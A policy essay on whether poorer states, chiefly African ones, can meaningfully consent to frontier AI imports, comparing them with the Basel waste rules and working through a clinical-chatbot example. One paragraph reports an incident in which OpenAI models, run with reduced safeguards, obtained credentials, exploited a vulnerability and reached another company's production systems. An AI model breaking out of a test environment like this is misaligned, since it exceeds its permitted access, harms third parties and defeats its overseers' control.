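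Officials in Kigali can read such results for free, which may be the cheapest safety capacity a small state can get. But the results concern hacking, so they don't help a nurse who wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound advice in Kinyarwanda about a child's fever, and British testers have little reason to test this. Segun and colleagues therefore propose an African AI safety institute and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

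Segun and colleagues list AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. Africa had none at the time of their paper, in August 2025. Kenya joined the international network of these institutes when it started in 2024, as the only African member, so a country can belong without having an institute. Segun and colleagues also found that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

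Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with AI strategies from thirteen states and the Union. They rated how much weight each document gave to development and to safety. Every strategy scored "high" on development, but six of the thirteen countries scored "low" on safety. Nine countries appear in both sets, so their strategies can be compared with what their leaders said.

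| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

Four countries give safety less attention in public than on paper, and only South Africa gives it more. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said this year, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". But these are two readers' judgements of a small number of documents, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that they measure how governments present AI, not what they can do about it. A ministry could say little about safety and still employ good engineers. The reverse is probably more common, since governments tend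 to promise more in their strategies than their institutions can carry out.

The risks that governments do mention are mostly those already present, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy also mentions the power of foreign platforms, and Nigeria's includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Governments say much less about dependence on a few foreign companies, or about very capable systems that might escape human control. One explanation is that a government short of clinics and electricity reasonably leaves uncertain dangers for later. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the explanation, because disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already happening, and because large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

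Capacity also depends on owning some of the machinery. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Africa makes none of the leading models, and Iluobe and Selvan describe it as largely a consumer of them. The continent does have some computing power, however. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Cassava and Mauritius Telecom Partner to Expand AI Services in Africa* (2026) reports on a Cape Town site with Nvidia chips, which its owner, Cassava Technologies, calls Africa's most powerful supercomputer. Mauritius Telecom may use it, and hopes to offer South African schools an AI tutor that it built for pupils in Mauritius. A state could at least compare that tutor with a foreign one.

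Poorer states also differ from one another. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) mentions India's effort to build its own language models and Brazil's plans for its own AI infrastructure. Rwanda, which accepted Anthropic's offer, had earlier worked with Singapore on a guide to AI policy for a group of 108 small states. Someone in its government therefore probably knew what to ask, though this doesn't prove that Rwanda examined the offer well.

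### Refusals and suspensions

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after users made it produce sexualised images of real people, including women who had not consented. Both restored access within weeks, after its owners promised safeguards. Neither government needed a laboratory to make this decision, because the images were public and anyone could see what was wrong with them. Finding out what a chatbot might do before it does harm takes much more capacity.

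In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI that scanned people's irises and gave them cryptocurrency in return. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the data, partly because it had not properly assessed the privacy risks and had induced people to consent by paying them. Worldcoin is not frontier AI, but the case shows that an ordinary data protection law and a working court can be enough to stop a foreign firm. In this case, though, hundreds of thousands of Kenyans had signed up before the government stepped in.

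The Kenyan government evidently sees caution and adoption as compatible. On 21 September 2026, the day before Kenya signed with Anthropic, President William Ruto joined representatives of 20 countries in asking for stronger international oversight of advanced AI, Radio Generation reports. Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed too. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed safety protocols.

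### Shut out of the strongest models

States that make no frontier models also have the opposite complaint, that producing states can cut off their access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and conclude that access is a privilege the producing state can withdraw within days.

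Both work at a British university, and they worry that countries without the best models will be less able to defend their networks against attackers who have them. The argument also applies to poorer states, though perhaps less strongly for now. Both acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A ministry with a small budget would probably gain more from fixing those than from the newest model.

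Almost no state can afford to build a rival to the most advanced models, whose cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. A state that matched today's leading budget and then kept its spending constant would, within three years, be spending between an eighth and a fortieth as much as the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest steps, including guarantees of access, shared regional computing and open-weight models as a reserve. Kimi K3 shows that such a reserve is useful but limited. It completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times.

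Companies sell governments "sovereign" clouds, computing centres and language models, promising independence from foreign technology. Yew and colleagues doubt that a state can buy independence from the firms it would depend on. They compare these offers to the concessions that gave oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, though they acknowledge that the oil companies were buying a resource and the AI companies are selling one.

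The June order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so programmers in Rwanda's ministries could presumably keep using them. If it had covered every model, the government would have had little recourse. A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent, and unless the unpublished text of this one is unusual, Rwanda could not have held Anthropic to it.

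## Does the doubt about consent carry over to frontier AI?

The American government apparently restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it worried about cyberattacks. An argument based on the Basel ban would instead restrict exports on the ground that a poor state's consent to receive a model is worth little. Nobody appears to have applied the Basel Convention to frontier AI in this way, though authors have borrowed from neighbouring fields, chiefly research ethics. No published study seems to have tested whether the four defects of consent carry over, so that remains a matter for argument.

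### "Dumping" as a word for AI

The closest link to waste law is in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It cites a 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report scientific studies showing that this would not endanger people or marine life. A similar rule for AI would make developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The article concedes that reversing the burden of proof like this does not yet have enough international support. The treaty also doesn't help with the question of consent, because the sea has no government that could agree to the waste.

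Other authors compare AI with "ethics dumping", a term the European Commission coined in 2013 for research that organisations carry out abroad in ways that would be unacceptable at home. *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) gives the example of cervical cancer screening trials in India. Women in the control group received no screening, although effective screening already existed, and informed consent was missing.

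Floridi's *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019) extended the term to digital technology and divided it into two steps. A company does research abroad that would be unethical at home, then brings the results back. For example, it might train a face recognition system on personal data in a country with weak privacy law and sell the system in the EU, where the training would have been illegal. *Decolonial AI* (2020) reports that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools in Kenya and Nigeria partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's.

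In ethics dumping, the poor country supplies patients or data and the rich one gets the product. In the waste trade, the rich country keeps the product and sends the poor one the harmful part. A chatbot for clinics fits neither pattern well, because the country that bears the risk also gets the benefit. Of the deals poorer states have signed, El Salvador's school tutor comes nearest to ethics dumping, because its pupils would be using the tutor while xAI develops the methods and datasets it expects to gain from the project. Rwanda's coding tools for civil servants hardly fit either pattern.

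Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024), in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, use "ethics dumping" more broadly, to mean placing ethical responsibility on people who are not equipped to carry it. Their example is OpenAI's decision not to watermark text written by ChatGPT, after almost 30 per cent of the users it surveyed said they would use the product less if it did. Teachers and editors then had to find out for themselves who had used it. That burden falls on schools in rich and poor countries alike. Floridi likewise counted the testing of self-driving cars in American states as a possible case of dumping, because the United States had not joined a treaty requiring a driver to be in control. The term therefore gives little support for distinguishing between rich and poor countries, although Floridi thinks dumping is more likely where institutions are weak or regimes are corrupt.

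### Wanting the fee and wanting the thing

A government that agrees to take hazardous waste for disposal usually wants the fee, not the waste, while one that agrees to take AI usually wants the AI itself. Iluobe and Selvan note that Nigeria links AI to its goal of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and that Rwanda wants to be an AI hub for the continent. Need may push a ministry into an AI deal as hard as it pushed Guinea-Bissau towards its waste contract, but its consent is better evidence that it expects the import itself to help.

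The pressure on poor states is clearer in the terms of the deals. According to van Kolfschooten and colleagues, foreign technology companies have given African governments free AI and other tools in exchange for access to their citizens' data. The ministry gets the tool while citizens bear the burden, much as villagers near a dump would have borne the burden of a deal that earned their government a fee. Few citizens would know about the exchange.

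A free offer can also be dumping in the older commercial sense. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor trace the word to companies that sell cheaply until local competitors give up. Suppose a local firm sells each clinic an AI assistant for $20 a month, and a foreign company then gives the clinics a better one free for three years. The local firm closes, and when the free period ends, the ministry has to bargain with the only supplier left, even if nobody planned it.

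The 1989 Basel rules relied on both the exporting and the importing government to check each shipment of waste. *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South* (Javed, 2025) describes an American plan that combines deregulation at home with exports of a US-controlled "AI technology stack". If the exporting government is promoting the product and loosening its own rules, the importing government may have to do most of the checking.

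These are reasons for published terms, limits on data use and an agreed price after the free period. They do little to justify a ban, which would deny the government what it wanted and leave it just as short of money. The best argument for a common rule based on pressure is that governments may adopt AI faster than they would like for fear of falling behind their neighbours. Poor states had a similar reason to want a joint ban on waste. But rich states are also racing to adopt AI, so a ban on exports only to poor states would leave the poor states further behind.

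### What the maker does not know

An exporter of waste can usually have the drums analysed, but the developer of a frontier model cannot list everything it will do, even after testing it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue" and blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Even so, a leading American developer did not foresee what its models would do in its own test.

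If ignorance of the risk invalidates consent, American and German consent to frontier AI is doubtful too. Nobody in either country can predict what next year's model will do as confidently as a chemist in Hamburg could tell an African ministry what was in a load of slag. Ignorance might then be a reason to release such models more slowly everywhere, but not a reason to treat OECD countries differently from the rest, as the Ban Amendment does.

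Poorer states do lack one kind of knowledge that richer ones largely have, which is whether a model is safe where their own people use it. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes between dangers that come from what a model can do and dangers that arise where people use it. She reports that an international scientific panel found machine translations that mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite research in which a tool for detecting breast cancer worked less well in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries. A model that passes safety tests in London can still be unsafe in a clinic that uses a language the testers didn't try.

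This ignorance should be easier to fix than ignorance about waste. Guinea had to ask for foreign help to find out whether the ash on its island was dangerous. A nurse who speaks the language can notice when a translation confuses an antibiotic with an insecticide, probably before an engineer in San Francisco does. The ministry needs access to the model before clinics start using it, some paid hours from nurses, and a company that will act on what they find.

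### After the model arrives

An AI service that runs on the company's servers may change after a ministry approves it, because the company can replace the model behind it, whereas battery scrap stays much the same. One examination before import therefore settles less than it would for waste. Weak capacity matters most after approval, when the ministry has to notice if the advice gets worse, trace the clinics that relied on it, and get the service corrected or switched off.

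Segun and colleagues found that African countries did have computer incident response teams. Such a team could deal with stolen medical records but would be unlikely to notice that a chatbot had begun to underrate fevers in small children. Orembo adds that transparency reports and voluntary commitments work only where courts, regulators and journalists can turn a disclosure into consequences. For similar reasons, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect much more capable systems to disproportionately affect countries with weak state institutions and other long-standing vulnerabilities (*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, 2024).

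Some of the necessary capacity is ordinary, however. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. A clinic could let the tool suggest a treatment but not order one, and block its access to the national patient register. It could also keep its paper guidelines so nurses can carry on if the service fails.

A ministry can stop using a hosted model in an afternoon, while buried waste may stay in the ground permanently. But a clinic that has stopped training nurses in the old procedures cannot return to them as quickly, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

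A waste company sees little of its drums after they land, but a company that hosts a model processes every question the clinics ask. It could notice a sudden run of strange advice sooner than any ministry, which is a reason to require it to monitor the service. Monitoring would reduce privacy, however, because a foreign firm would be examining conversations about patients.

### Rulers who buy tools against their own people

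A corrupt official who sells a waste permit wants the money and may not care about the harm, but a ruler who buys surveillance tools to use against his opponents intends the harm. His consent is strong evidence that the purchase serves his own interests, and also evidence that it threatens the people he plans to watch.

Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police used facial recognition cameras and claimed the cameras helped track down more than 836 suspects. Activists objected because of the government's human rights record, and activists in Zimbabwe feared similar misuse of cameras in the city of Bulawayo. Neither example proves a corrupt purchase, since police also catch ordinary criminals. But Wenar's test for a dictator's oil sales requires that citizens can find out about them and object safely. That test is even harder to meet here, because objecting to the next purchase becomes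 more dangerous once the cameras are running.

Most such tools are not frontier AI. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy treats the computing power used to train a system as a measure of its danger, and so overlooks surveillance systems that are exported to African, South-East Asian and Latin American states and do not rely on large language models. An export ban limited to frontier models would also miss these systems. Frontier models could still make repression worse, for example by reading and sorting more private messages than a police force could employ people to read.

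Some campaigners already make an argument about AI that resembles the case for the Basel ban. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain systems, such as those for social scoring, as incompatible with human rights. But AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, points out that the prohibitions cover only systems sold or used in the EU, so companies may still export banned systems. In Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, a spokesman called this a "flagrant double-standard".

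Unlike Article 4A, the remedy they imply would stop exports to every country, but only of a few tools with a harmful purpose. This seems better, because police in rich countries can abuse surveillance too. Amnesty International bases its case against facial recognition partly on research in New York, where a ban on exports to states outside the OECD would not protect people.

### Can a state keep its own AI at home?

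Campaigners for the Basel ban also argued that those who produce waste should deal with it themselves. The makers of frontier AI don't have the same duty, because a model is a product, while waste is what remains after making or using one. A rich state that kept its hazardous waste at home would spare other states a burden, whereas keeping its best models at home would keep the benefit from them. Discarded servers are comparable to other hazardous waste, but the Convention already covers them as electronic waste.

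Two parts of the waste rules are easier to transfer to AI. Under the 1989 Convention, the state where the waste was produced could not pass its duty of sound management to the importing state, even with that state's consent. A similar rule for AI would keep the developer answerable for faults in its model even after a ministry had agreed to use it. The Convention also made exporting states take back shipments that could not be completed as agreed. The equivalent would be a duty to repair or withdraw a failing model and pay for the clinics' return to their old procedures. A company can repair or withdraw a model on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded.

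EU rules on medicines offer a precedent for placing a duty on the producer. Since 2004, a company that wants to sell a new medicine in the EU has had to state that any trials it ran outside the Union met the EU's ethical requirements. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues report that between 2005 and 2011 the trials behind such applications included 23,165 patients in Africa. They propose a similar condition for AI, so that a company could not sell a system in Europe if it had gathered data for it unethically elsewhere. They admit there is little data on whether the medicines rule changed how companies treated patients abroad.

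This proposal would protect the people whose data go into a model, but would do nothing for those who receive its advice. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues also warn that such European rules can impose Western norms on poorer countries. Their other suggestion, an agreement to obtain prior informed consent and share the benefits, might reduce that risk if poorer states help write it. Even then, a clinic that lacks the equipment to run an algorithm would gain little from a share in it.

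### Five rules for one health ministry

Suppose a low-income state's clinics handle two million consultations a year, and a foreign developer offers the clinics a model that advises nurses. Four fifths of patients speak the main language, in which the model prevents five serious mistakes in every 1,000 consultations. The others speak a minority language, in which it causes ten in every 1,000. Nobody has yet tested the model in the minority language. The table compares what would happen over three years under different rules.

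| Rule | Mistakes prevented, main language | Mistakes caused, minority language | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket export ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare consent | 24,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Consent with independent testing, three months' delay | 22,000 | 0 | 22,000 |
| Consent after proof of capacity, two years' delay | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Developer must withhold, fault unknown to it | 24,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
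| Developer must withhold, fault known to it | 24,000 | 0 | 24,000 |

The invented figures favour the model because it helps most patients. With the same error rates, bare consent would be worse than the ban if more than a third of patients spoke the minority language. The figures for testing and proof of capacity depend on someone finding the fault and switching the model off in that language.

**The blanket ban** protects the minority but gives up the chance to prevent 24,000 mistakes for everyone else. It would also work less well in practice than in the table if it covered the ministry but not free chatbots, because nurses could still consult those on their phones, without testing or supervision.

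The ban's harm to the state would also grow over time. Without the model, the state would have fewer people who know how to use and judge such systems, and would be in a weaker position when it next had to decide about one. Gupta and Reddie make a related complaint about American controls, which they say amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for poorer countries. The framework that the United States issued in January 2025 sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips and trained models, with streamlined access for allies and quotas for many others. Gupta and Reddie argue that the tiers reflected alliances and supply chains more than any demonstrated danger. Washington announced within four months that it would rescind the framework. It designed the tiers to protect its own security, but a ban meant to protect the recipients could exclude the same countries.

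Under **bare consent**, the ministry makes the decision and gets the blame. After the mistakes come to light, the developer can say the ministry accepted the risk, and the ministry can say the nurses should have checked. This is close to what Bélisle-Pipon and Victor mean by ethics dumping. The minority patients bear all the harm, although the country as a whole is better off.

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, is a precedent for a pure consent rule. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, the treaty's procedure tells importing states which chemicals are hazardous but does not ban any. That works when someone already knows the hazard. In the example, nobody has tested the model in the minority language, so the ministry could receive every document the developer has and still learn nothing about the fault. Even a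 fully informed state cannot consent on behalf of other states that the model might harm.

**Independent testing** works well in the example because the fault is common. If the model gives dangerous advice once in every 100 consultations in the minority language, 300 test cases have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one dangerous answer. At ten minutes a case, a nurse could check them in 50 hours. The three months' delay would be worth it even if the testers had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault. But for the same chance of catching a failure that happened once in 100,000 consultations, the testers would need about 300,000 cases, so they would probably miss it. They would also have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

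Someone also has to employ the testers. The British and American institutes have other priorities, and their access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Orembo thinks few of Africa's 54 countries could sustain an institute of their own, and proposes a shared one under the African Union. A shared institute could request access on behalf of many governments, which a developer would find harder to refuse. Until it exists, testing help may come from the developer or a friendly donor, neither of which is fully independent.

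The EU requires proof of capacity for exports of non-hazardous waste. Applying the same rule to AI would give the ministry a reason to train inspectors, but the countries with the worst clinics would probably wait longest. The rule is also partly circular for AI, since a ministry learns to monitor a clinical model largely by running one. The ministry could instead start with five clinics and extend the service only after the staff had shown that they could find and report mistakes. Someone would still have to judge the results, and a rich state doing so might be tempted to favour its own companies or allies.

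**The developer's duty to withhold** would copy the exporting state's duty, under the 1989 waste rules, to refuse a shipment when it has reason to expect bad management. As the two rows in the table show, a developer that has never tried the minority language has no reason to expect harm, so the duty gives it an incentive not to test. Adding a duty to test in every language that the clinics use would close most of this gap, but the developer might then decide that the language is not worth the expense and leave its speakers without the system.

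A developer might also withhold too much. A company afraid of being sued over the minority language might withdraw the whole service, much as Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026, and majority-language speakers would lose a tool that worked. Voters in the ministry's country could not remove the company's managers, whereas an exporting government would at least have to answer to someone for the decision.

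The duty to withhold works better alongside independent testing than alone. Once testers have told the developer about the fault, the developer can no longer claim it had no reason to expect harm. It would have to switch the model off in the minority language, and the ministry would not need to rely on its weak enforcement powers. If the developer later fixed the fault, the same 50 hours of a nurse's time could show whether the repair had worked well enough to try the model on those patients.
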